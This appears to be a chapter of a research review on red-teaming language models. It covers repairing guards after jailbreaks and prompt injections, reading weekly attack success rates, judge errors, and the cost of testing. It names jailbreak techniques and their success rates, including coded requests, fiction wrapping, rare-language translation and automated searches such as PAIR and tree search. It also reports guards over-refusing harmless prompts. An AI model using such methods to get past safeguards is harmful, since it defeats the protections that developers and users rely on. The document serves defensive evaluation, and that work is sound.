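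For example, a user might ask an innocent question about pesticide safety and get an answer that goes on to explain how to make a poison. Without the rule, Astroware might train the input guard to block questions about pesticides. Under the rule, a reviewer marks where the answer becomes harmful and pairs that answer with a safe one to the same question, and the output guard learns from both. The rule still requires judgment, since reviewers could disagree about what the input guard could have recognized. It also covers only repairs to the guards, when removing one of the agent's permissions might be better.

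The July report left a curve of improvement over successive cycles to future work, and the November report's account of the competition doesn't include one either. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, which describes an earlier guard that the company trained partly on attacks from a paid competition, gives a single before-and-after comparison. The guard's average F1 on seven public tests rose from 85.8 to 86.5. (F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful inputs or blocks harmless ones.) The false alarm rate rose on three of the seven tests, in one case from 8.6% to 10.5%. The guard also had other new training data, and the tests were general ones, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the repaired attacks still work.

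### Fast repairs and slow ones

A developer can usually repair a weakness in several places. Gavish describes four layers of defense that Google updates in Workspace when it learns of a new prompt injection.

The fastest repair is a configuration change to the central rules that control which tools Gemini can use in sequence, how it cleans up web links, and when it must ask the user for confirmation. In an emergency, Google can add a "point fix", such as a filter that blocks a particular pattern of text. Gavish says these changes take effect faster than retraining, but gives no times for any layer.

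Google also retrains its classifiers on synthetic variants of the new attack and revises the instructions for the language models it uses as defenses. Changing an instruction is quick, but Google tests and rewrites it repeatedly, which takes longer. The most fundamental repair is to train Gemini itself to ignore commands hidden in the material it reads. OpenAI has made the same kind of repair to the agent in its Atlas browser.

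A text filter is quick to write because nobody has to work out why the attack succeeded. For the same reason it is narrow, and an attacker may get past it by rewording the attack. Some configuration changes are broader. Requiring confirmation before any email leaves the account, for example, would obstruct many attacks, but it would add a step for every user, and some would soon confirm without reading the prompt.

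A retrained classifier can recognize attack wordings that nobody has written down, but the team has to collect examples, train it and check the result. Retraining the main model can protect it wherever customers use it, but it risks changing the model's answers to unrelated prompts, so this fix needs the most retesting. A team can add a text filter the same day and remove it once the retrained classifier is ready.

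A small trained add-on is a middle option between changing the prompt and retraining the whole model. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested one on Gemma-9B, and the success rate of three jailbreak methods fell from 100% to 0%. Adding safety instructions to the prompt instead left it at 100%. But the model started with no safety alignment, so it had more room to improve than a commercial developer's model, which would already refuse most harmful requests.

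To check a repair, Google simulates attacks on Workspace apps with the new defense on and then off. It uses the same test materials both times, so the difference in results shows the repair's effect.

### Learning a technique from one example

A repair to a guard is much more useful if it also stops attacks that nobody has reported yet. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a guard could learn to block a whole attack technique from a few examples.

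They used six jailbreak techniques against three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, each behind an input guard. They ran every technique on 100 harmful requests to produce the examples and on a different 100 for the main test. For a harder test, they altered each technique and used another 100 requests. For example, one technique disguises requests with a code, and the altered version used a code that wasn't in the examples.

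A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of the observed attacks for each technique. The researchers used these to compare five repairs:

- filtering text patterns
- retraining the guard
- training a simple classifier
- showing the guard the most similar known attacks
- adding protective text to the user's prompt

Retraining the guard worked best. With one example of each technique, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold in the main test and more than 15-fold against the altered techniques. Text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold in the main test but did much worse against the altered techniques, as expected of a narrow repair. Most of retraining's benefit depended on the imitations. Without them, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with 1.3% when the guard trained on the full set.

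Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but this may not hold for other harmless requests. Those used for training and testing came from the same public collection, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the guard partly learned to recognize it. The test also assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. Even a very fast repair comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm.

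Later work tried to find new attacks automatically as well. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that looks for unusual prompts and trains on them. The guard reached its best performance against each new wave of attacks after a median of two updates. But Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that it didn't react to two new kinds of misinformation, because the requests looked ordinary.

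Ming and colleagues built a competing system for Sangfor, a security company that sells a guard to businesses. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. The system then generates about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in five hours, checks and trims them in three, and retrains the guard in six. The whole repair takes 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs a second round of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did most of the work by hand.

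Ming and colleagues also published the closest thing to the curve that HaloGuard lacks. They tested the original guard and six successive updates, each prompted by a different threat, on all six threats. The table gives the F1 scores, with the threats in the order that Sangfor addressed them.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its repair | Just after its repair | After all six repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
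| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guard kept almost everything it learned, probably because Sangfor retrains it on the data from all the earlier repairs. But those repairs helped little against the next threat. For the last five threats, the earlier updates added between 3 and 11 points, while the update made for that threat added between 11 and 74. This suggests that each new threat needs its own repair and that the guard doesn't become robust in general.

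Sangfor measured its own product, and these are only six of the 15 threats it dealt with. Nobody revised the attacks after each update, so the scores don't show how the guard would do against an adaptive attacker. But the final guard scored between 92 and 97 on attacks rebuilt from three academic papers, which suggests it learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic.

### What a hasty repair can break

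The simplest way to stop a new attack is to block everything that resembles it. Sangfor's original guard already did this with role-play, catching 97% of the harmful requests but also blocking 67% of the harmless ones. The repair had to make it allow more harmless requests. Afterwards, it caught about 98% of the harmful requests and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones.

Testing a repair on ordinary requests can miss this kind of over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defenses that add protective text to the prompt. The refusal rate was below 1% on ordinary reasoning, math and coding tasks, but the defenses raised it by 8 and 16 percentage points on harmless requests that sound dangerous. A team should therefore store such requests alongside its attacks and add some that closely resemble each attack that prompts a repair.

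A hasty fix for over-refusal can fail too. Lenin and colleagues relabeled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. The guard's false alarm rate halved, but the share of harmful answers it caught fell by 17 percentage points because it had started to treat whole topics as safe. They later paired every safe answer with a harmful answer to the same prompt.

Over-refusal can also mostly affect people the testers don't represent. The smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 blocked 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in European and Semitic languages. The weekly competition accepts only English, so it is unlikely to expose this problem, however many cycles Astroware runs.

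A repair can also fit the examples without fixing the weakness. While developing the output guard, Lenin and colleagues trained it on pairs of safe and harmful answers, with a different model writing each side. The share of new pairs it judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six public tests rose by only 0.16 points. They think the guard had partly learned to recognize each model's writing style.

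*Contamination safe continual learning for AI guard models*, a funding request by a HaloGuard 1.0 author, argues that training a guard directly on found attacks can teach it their wording and weaken its older protections. Instead, a reviewer would describe the weakness that a group of attacks exploits, and a model would write new training examples from that description. The team would hold the original attacks out of training. The project has no results yet.

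Some repairs make a system worse elsewhere. In one round of work on HaloGuard 2.0, a version trained only on corrective examples scored 69.1 on the public tests, down from 72.8 before the repair. Averaging its weights with those of the old guard solved the problem, and the released version scored 83.6. The gain may overstate the improvement on other material, because Lenin and colleagues had based some corrective examples on the guard's errors in those tests, although they excluded exact copies. In an earlier round, however, averaging lowered the share of harmful answers that the guard caught as they turned harmful, from 72.6% to 47.6%.

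*PatchBench* (2026) helps testers look for such damage when a developer alters a model's internal signals to stop a single failure. It collects prompts and the harmful answers a particular model gave to them. A tester can check whether the repair stops a given harmful answer and whether it spoils the model's answers to similar prompts.

Sangfor uses a fixed rule to decide whether to release each update. The guard has to score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. In-between cases get a second round of training. A person takes over after two failures.

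The limit on losses compares each update only with the one before, so a guard could lose 4 points on the same old threat in each of five updates, pass every time, and end up 20 points worse. The table shows no such decline at Sangfor, but a team could still rule it out by comparing each update with the guard's best past score on that threat.

### When findings outnumber repairs

Suppose a team confirms 12 findings a week but can repair only eight. Each week adds four to the backlog, so after a year the number still open is

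(12 − 8) × 52 = 208

If the team repairs the oldest findings first, a finding that joins the end of this queue waits 208 / 8 = 26 weeks. Anyone who discovers the same attack independently can use it until then. If the search doubled to 24 findings a week and the team still repaired 8 a week, 832 would be open after a year. Those extra findings would help only if they included more serious failures and the team repaired those first.

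Raising the repair rate to 12 a week would stop the backlog from growing, but the 208 already in it would remain. At 16 a week, the team would need another year to clear them. If two of the eight repairs each week fail because they only block the original wording, the team completes six, and the backlog after a year is 312.

Broader repairs reduce the number of repairs needed. If the 12 weekly findings come from five techniques, and each repair stops a whole technique, five repairs a week are enough. This is a strong reason to spend longer on each one. But the team should replay every finding in a group before closing the group, or it could shrink the backlog simply by grouping findings more loosely. It should also keep a finding open while only a text filter is blocking the attack.

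Sangfor's staff used to handle three or four new threats a month, or six to eight in two months. Between April and June 2026, 15 arrived, which would have left the staff with a backlog. The automated system closed 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a less common language, and passed it to the staff.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) removes people from the process. It searches for new jailbreak datasets and papers, then updates the reference material that its guard uses. It chooses datasets partly by popularity, so it may be slow to pick up an attack that few people have noticed. Ming and colleagues chose to keep a person at the start of each repair. This takes longer, but it makes it harder for an attacker to slip misleading examples into the guard's training.

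## How to read a weekly attack success rate

Suppose the attack success rate of a weekly replay rises from 2% to 4%. The system may have become twice as easy to attack, or it may not have changed. With 200 attempts a week, the rise is from four successful attacks to eight, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large in about a quarter of pairs of weeks.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

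A team has to choose how often it will tolerate each kind of mistake. A common choice is a test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, with 80% power, which means it detects a real change of the stated size 80% of the time. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the number of attempts needed in each week is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

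The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The team divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small change takes many attempts. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,820 attempts a week. A team that made 200 attempts a week would detect a doubling from 2% to 4% about one time in five.

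Lower failure rates also require larger samples. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test of six models run by Scale AI, which sells red-teaming. The two best models produced violations on under 1% of 1,849 prompts. Kaur calculates that telling a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,670 prompts per model, so even a test with 1,849 prompts would usually miss a rise from 0.5% to 1%.

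A replay sends the same attacks each week, so the team can do better by comparing results attack by attack. Suppose it runs 200 distinct attacks once each. Six that failed last week succeed this week, and none that succeeded last week fail. If the system hadn't changed, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, so all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). The team needs each attack's result from both weeks, because the weekly totals don't show which attacks switched.

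### What a week without failures shows

If 3,000 independent attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, each attempt has a 99.9% chance of passing, and

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so a clean week would happen about one time in 20. Any higher rate would make it rarer still. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n attempts with no failures, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

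The attempts have to be independent, and prompts built from the same template usually aren't. Suppose the 3,000 prompts come from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction, which Kaur recommends as an approximation, divides the number of attempts by

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4

That leaves effectively about 880 independent attempts and raises the upper limit to roughly 0.34%. An adaptive search reduces the effective sample much more. Kaur counts an expert's hundred attempts as one trial if each depends on the model's answer to the previous one. A second trial would have to start over with a different person or random seed. In either case, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

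### Fifty-five categories for a year

Suppose a team divides its attacks into 55 categories of harm and tests each one for a change every week at the 5% level. If nothing changes all year, it should expect

55 × 52 × 0.05 = 143

false alarms, or almost three a week. People would soon stop investigating them.

One remedy is to run a single test on the overall rate across all categories, which cuts the expected number of false alarms to 2.6 a year. But this pooled test can miss a serious problem in one category. If one of 55 categories rises from 2% to 40% and the rest stay at 2%, the overall rate rises only to 2.7%. With about 1,140 attempts a week, or 21 per category, the test would usually miss that increase.

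The team can catch a rise in a single category by also setting a stricter threshold for each category, such as four failures in 21 attempts. If the long-run rate is 2%, fewer than one category in a thousand should reach that threshold by chance each week. Across 55 categories, that means about two false alarms a year. A category whose rate had risen to 40% would reach the threshold 99% of the time, but one whose rate had only doubled to 4% would rarely reach it, so the team would have to combine several weeks of results to detect the smaller change.

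A control chart combines weeks automatically. One common type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up how far each week's failures exceed an allowance. Take a team that makes 200 attempts a week at a normal failure rate of 2%, which gives about four failures. It sets the allowance at six, halfway between four and the eight it would expect if the rate doubled. Each week it calculates

new total = old total + failures − 6

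and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The alarm sounds when the total reaches six. Weeks with seven, eight, eight and seven failures give totals of 1, 3, 5 and 6, so the alarm sounds in the fourth week, although none of those weeks looked alarming alone. With these settings, the chart would take a little under four weeks on average to detect a doubling and would give a false alarm about once in seven years. It does assume that the team knows the normal rate well.

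A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off on medical risk models in 48 runs, each with a deliberate change. Doubling the threshold raised the average time between false alarms from 10 batches of patients to 52. But the chart detected 38 of the changes instead of 41, and the average delay rose from 1.46 batches to 2.87. If the number of attempts varies from week to week, the threshold has to vary too. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) recommends recalculating it to keep the false alarm rate constant.

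The team can also rerun any test that raises an alarm. If each of the 143 false alarms were retested at the 5% level, only about seven would remain. The rerun should use fresh attempts on both the old and new versions of the system, because if last week's score was low by luck, comparing the rerun with that score would repeat the mistake. Reruns also miss some real changes. If each test has 80% power, both will detect a real change only 64% of the time, so the rerun should be larger than the original test.

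### The number of tries

If a request draws a harmful answer 2% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 independent tries is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

A team that counts a request as broken after any harmful answer could see its score rise from 18% to 64% just by raising the number of tries per request from 10 to 50. Weekly scores therefore need a fixed number of tries and a fixed rule for stopping early.

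Two systems with the same one-try score can also differ greatly over many tries. In one system, every request might draw a harmful answer 2% of the time, while in another, 2% of requests might always draw one and the rest never. Both score 2% on one try, but after 50 tries at each request, the first scores 64% and the second still scores 2%. A persistent attacker can therefore get harmful answers to far more requests from the first system, so it makes sense to chart the score for one try and for many.

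Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar effect when they varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose words. They sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at each of 49 settings. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with randomness because more requests had a small chance of success.

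They also criticize an earlier comparison that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the second had one. In a separate test, simply asking Llama 2 each harmful question 50 times, with highly random sampling, succeeded on 83% of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Much of an elaborate attack's apparent strength may therefore come from extra tries.

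Readers can't always calculate the rate they need from published figures. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported failures on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were failures. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a failure, but not how often a user would get a bad answer.

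### How a change of procedure reordered attacks

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, shows how much these choices can matter. The researchers ran eight attacks against three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The other two methods used a classifier trained on human preferences and a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

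On one of the models, Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and one that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded 32% of the time. The researchers then allowed each attack at most five answers per request. This raised the fiction attack's limit from one answer to five and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one. The rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16%, and the fiction attack's rose to 66%. The new limit changed both the number of answers and the way the rewriting attack searched, so it's unclear from this experiment how much each contributed.

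The choice of judge had an even larger effect. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight attacks by keyword matching (96%) and the lowest by the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers to this attack, and 31 just translated the request back into English. The success rate in the repeated-request test fell from 100% by keyword matching to 50% by the Qwen3 judge for a similar reason, as some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent.

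The Qwen3 judge was stricter than the classifier in some cases but more lenient on the fiction attack, where it counted 56 successes among 150 results and the classifier counted none. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was right, and nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels for this task. The same model also helped guide some of the attacks. The researchers didn't repeat the full experiment and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. The gap between 96% and 2.7% is far too large to be luck, but the exact rankings could change in another run.

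### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The first two rows of the table show its score on 10,000 answers before and after the true failure rate doubles. The third row shows the original system after the team switches to a judge that catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

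| | Harmful answers | Correct flags | False flags | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 100 | 90 | 198 | 2.9% |
| Old judge, failures doubled | 200 | 180 | 196 | 3.8% |
| New judge, system unchanged | 100 | 95 | 495 | 5.9% |

At the start, more than two-thirds of the old judge's flags are false, so doubling the number of real failures raises the score by less than a third. Replacing the judge doubles the score even though the system hasn't changed. If the developer fixed every failure, the score from the old judge would still be 2%.

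Each extra try at a request gives the judge another chance to flag a safe answer by mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, with independent errors. If a test allows 50 tries per request, that judge will count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks even when none of the answers is harmful.

High overall accuracy isn't enough to make a judge's scores comparable, because the judge can make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both actually fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge's results put the failure rate at 60% for one and 46% for the other. A new model version could therefore change the score by writing in a different style, even if it is no more or less safe.

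Automated judges did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). One judge had flagged 6,642 answers to attacks as harmful, but the people who labelled them found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. The test was hard because the first judge had already flagged every answer in it. Judges should do better on ordinary results, where many answers are plain refusals, but the test resembles the job of deciding which flagged answers are harmful.

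Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In most of the Italian study's tests, its panel of five rejected between a quarter and five-sixths of the first judge's flags, which suggests that those flags needed checking. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

A judge can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-service transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure, so even a score of zero put no useful limit on the true rate. Randomly checking the answers a judge passed might not help much. In the first row of the table, the old judge passes 9,712 answers. If a person reads 300 of them and finds nothing harmful, then by the rule of three about 1% of the 9,712 could still be harmful, which is about 97 answers and more than the 90 the judge caught.

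### A calibration set that stays the same

A team can measure a judge's errors with a calibration set, a fixed collection of saved answers that people have labelled harmful or safe. The set needs plenty of harmful answers, which the team has to collect deliberately because a random sample would contain too few. It should also include refusals, borderline answers, incoherent text, and every language and type of attack in the weekly test. Nobody should use it to train the judge or tune its instructions.

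The team rescores the whole set whenever it changes the judge's model, instructions or threshold, because even small edits can change verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning and found that up to 9.1% of verdicts flipped, beyond those that flipped when they reran the same text. For three of the four smaller judges they tested, moving the exceptions to the front was the most disruptive edit. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra flips. Weng and colleagues suggest publishing each judge with a card that records its version, settings and last audit. A team that rents its judge through an API should also rescore the set on a schedule, in case the provider changes the model without notice.

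Suppose the set holds 500 harmful answers and 3,000 safe ones. The old judge flags 450 and 60 of them, and the new judge flags 475 and 150. Those are the error rates in the table, so the team knows before the switch that its score will jump. It can then correct each score with a formula from medical testing, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models:

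true rate = (score − false positive rate) / (share of failures caught − false positive rate)

The correction gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1% for the old judge and (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 1% for the new one, which shows that the system didn't change.

The corrected rate is accurate only if the judge's error rates are estimated accurately. Even with 3,000 safe answers, the old judge's false positive rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 2.5%, which puts the corrected rate between 0.4% and 1.6%. Smaller sets can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one set had only three labels of the kind needed to estimate false positives, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. When failures are this rare, having a person confirm every flagged answer gives a more reliable count of the failures the judge caught.

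The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on new answers as on the saved ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a team can reuse one calibration set for several models only if this holds. A new model may phrase its refusals in ways that are new to the judge. The team should therefore label some answers from each new version and keep them separate from the fixed set, which can show changes in the judge only if it stays the same.

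*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a control chart to track how often people disagree with the judge on randomly chosen cases. A rise could mean that the judge, the system or the mix of cases has changed, so all three should be reviewed after an alarm.

When the team replaces a judge, it should run the old and new judges side by side for a few weeks and mark the change on the chart. If it has saved the model's old answers, it can rescore them with the new judge and rebuild the earlier part of the series.

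### Separate charts for replay and search

Replay and search scores belong on separate charts. If the attacks, number of tries, settings and judge stay fixed, a lasting rise in the replay score suggests that the system has become weaker. A search score can also rise because the attacking model has improved. Suppose 2% of 1,000 replay attempts and 10% of 1,000 search attempts succeed, for a combined score of 6%. If a better attacker raises the search rate to 20%, the combined score rises to 11% even though the system hasn't changed.

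A faulty attacker can make the system look safer than it is. In early tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Owiredu-Ashley trained a replacement, but in longer trial conversations it gradually stopped pursuing its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. In the main test, a pilot of 15 conversations, the replacement refused three times, always when attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini faced no attack on those turns, so part of its measured resistance came from the attacker's refusals. A search chart should therefore show how many attacks reached the system, along with the attacker's version and budget.

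Success rates from adaptive attack campaigns are noisier than they look, because each campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it sends. If two of ten campaigns succeed one week and five of ten the next, the difference could easily be due to chance.

An attacker that beats nearly every system is also a poor test of safety. Kaur compares two hypothetical attackers that both beat 90% of unsafe systems. One also beats 85% of acceptably safe systems, while the other beats only 10%. A single failed campaign by the second attacker is stronger evidence of safety than five failed campaigns by the first. A team can find out which kind of attacker it has by regularly running the attacker against an old version with known weaknesses and a version the team considers acceptable.

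## What repeated testing costs

Larger samples, extra tries and reruns make a weekly score more reliable, but each adds to the developer's costs. Those costs also include generating the tested model's answers, judging those answers, searching for new attacks, human review, maintaining the attack library, and providing a safe environment for the tests. For a chatbot, people's time can easily cost more than computing.

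### A budget for weekly replay

The computing cost of a year of replay is

attacks × tries per attack × price per try × runs per year

where the price per try covers both the answer and the verdict. Model providers charge by the token, at one rate for the text a model reads and a higher rate for the text it writes. On Anthropic's *Pricing* page in mid-November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $2 and $10.

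Suppose a developer whose product runs on Opus 5.5 replays 10,000 attacks every week, with five tries each, and uses Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. On each try, the tested model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500, and the judge reads 1,500 and writes 100. Counting tokens in millions, the 50,000 tries cost

answers: 50 × $4 + 25 × $20 = $700

verdicts: 75 × $2 + 5 × $10 = $200

Each run costs $900, or 1.8 cents per attempt, so weekly runs cost $46,800 a year. If the developer adds 200 attacks each week, the library grows to 20,200 attacks by the last week of the year, and the annual cost rises to about $70,700.

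Human review costs much more than computing. Suppose a person has to check 1% of the answers, spends five minutes on each, and costs the developer $100 an hour. Checking those 500 answers takes about 42 hours and costs about $4,200 a week, more than four times the cost of the computing. Review then costs about $217,000 a year, even if the library never grows.

Maintaining the library also takes staff time. If someone spends 15 minutes reproducing each new attack, checking it for duplicates and labelling it, 200 attacks a week take 50 hours and cost $5,000. Replaying the added attacks costs only about $460 a week on average. A program could add attacks without reviewing them, but any duplicates and broken variants would add to the cost of every later replay.

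### Which assumptions matter most

With a library of 10,000 attacks, replay and review together cost about $5,070 a week. The table shows the effect of doubling one assumption at a time.

| What doubles | Weekly cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks, or tries per attack | $10,130 | 100% |
| Share of answers reviewed, minutes per review, or hourly pay | $9,230 | 82% |
| Price of the tested model | $5,770 | 14% |
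| Price of the judge | $5,270 | 4% |

The developer chooses the number of attacks and tries, but the share of answers that need review depends on the judge and is harder to predict. Even if the system never failed, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would produce about 1,000 false alarms a week, which would cost about $8,300 to check.

List prices go out of date quickly. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic cut the price of its top models from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. This would lower the cost of 50,000 answers of this length from $1,750 to $1,400. The same answers would cost $2,625 on Claude Opus 4.1, an older model still on the price list. A worse judge would affect the total more than any of these price differences.

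Longer answers could cost more than the review. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens per try instead of 500, perhaps including reasoning that users never see but the provider charges for, the answers would cost $5,200 a run.

Testing agents costs even more. Anthropic gives the example of an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5 that reads 50,000 tokens, writes 15,000 and costs $0.58, including 8 cents for running time. At that price, 50,000 tries would cost $29,000 a run, or about $1.5 million a year if run weekly. Many tests would be much shorter, since an agent can follow or ignore an instruction hidden in an email within a few steps. But an agent may use tools that charge by the request. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, one purchase of a website's ownership history cost $1.29, more than twice the price of Anthropic's whole session. A developer that can afford five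 tries at each of 10,000 chatbot attacks every week may therefore have to test its agent with far fewer attempts.

### What a search costs

*TRACE* (2026) defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average amount spent per harmful request divided by the success rate, so it includes the money spent on requests that fail. If a search spends $2 on each request and succeeds on 10% of them, each success costs $20.

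In older results, this figure can vary widely between methods. Zhou and colleagues counted the language model calls that AutoRedTeamer and several other searches made for each harmful request. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024. PAIR uses one model to refine a request aimed at another, and AutoDAN-Turbo first builds a stock of strategies. The figures in the last column come from spreading the set-up calls over the 240 requests in the test, then applying the *TRACE* formula.

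| Search | Calls per request | Set-up calls | Success rate | Calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 14 | 82 | 82% | 17 |
| PAIR | 26 | none | 60% | 43 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 8 | 60,000 | 67% | 385 |
| Tree search | 762 | none | 60% | 1,270 |

AutoDAN-Turbo made the fewest calls per request but needed so much preparation that it would be worthwhile only over many more requests. Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer made 16 calls per request and tree search made 683. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much harder to break, and tree search succeeded on only 5% of requests. Each success therefore took about 14,500 calls, compared with about 44 for AutoRedTeamer.

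Call counts from different papers are hard to compare. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of only 26.4 calls per success for the same tree-search method, 35.3 for PAIR, and 7.9 for a new method, but its counts leave out most of the judging and it used a different collection of harmful requests. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) limited every method to ten calls to the tested model per request. Under that limit, its own method beat tree search by 68.1% to 54.6% on one collection of requests, but only by 72.0% to 70.9% on another.

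Some 2026 papers report costs in dollars, and the amounts are small. In *AutoRISE* (2026), two automated searches cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours, and trying the resulting attacks on another model cost $1 to $3. Judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending because three judges scored every answer. In the weekly replay budget, which has one judge, judging takes only 22% of the computing. *AMT-X* (2026) puts the cost of an attack over several turns of conversation at 6.7 cents, and more than two-thirds of that is for the tested models' answers. The experiments in *Proteus* (2026), which attacks the add-on skills that people install in agents, cost about $125 in total.

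These figures cover charges for using the models but not people's time. *Beyond Success Rate* states that its costs exclude servers, storage and analysts' review time. At $100 an hour, a five-minute check of one *AMT-X* attack would cost over 120 times as much as the attack itself.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's comparison of models, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated what it costs an attacker to find a universal jailbreak. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attempts needed to test each candidate attack and the number of candidates to be tested. They then corrected for near-duplicates, so that ten versions of one idea didn't count as ten separate weaknesses. The estimated cost was about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they used the rule of three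 to estimate a minimum of about $14,000 for these models. All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, which took skilled people to build.

Automated search can also create more work for people. The Dreadnode agent ran its 674 attacks in about three hours, but Help Net Security notes that a full assessment takes closer to days. Operators then have to decide which findings matter. In the article's hypothetical example, a dashboard shows 232 critical findings, which would take more than 19 hours to check at five minutes each.

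Paying people by the hour to search for attacks is expensive. At $100 an hour, the estimated 4,720 hours that people spent attacking Anthropic's classifiers would have cost $472,000. A bounty is usually cheaper because the developer pays only for qualifying findings, but the developer's staff still have to check the other reports.

### Why each new finding costs more

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used data from two popular fuzzers run on almost 300 open-source programs to study how the computing power needed to find software flaws grows as a search continues. Finding the same flaws twice as fast took twice as many machines, but finding each additional flaw in the same time could mean doubling the number of machines again.

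If a random input triggers a flaw with probability p, finding the flaw takes 1/p inputs on average, so doubling the speed of the search halves the wait. In the data, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But the search usually finds the common flaws first, leaving rarer ones. If there are as many one-in-10,000 flaws as one-in-1,000 flaws, finding the rarer group takes about ten times as many inputs.

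At 1.8 cents per attempt, finding a weakness in a language model through random attacks would cost about $18 on average if one attempt in 1,000 exposes it, and about $1,800 if one in 100,000 does. Once the successful attack is in the library, trying it five more times costs 9 cents.

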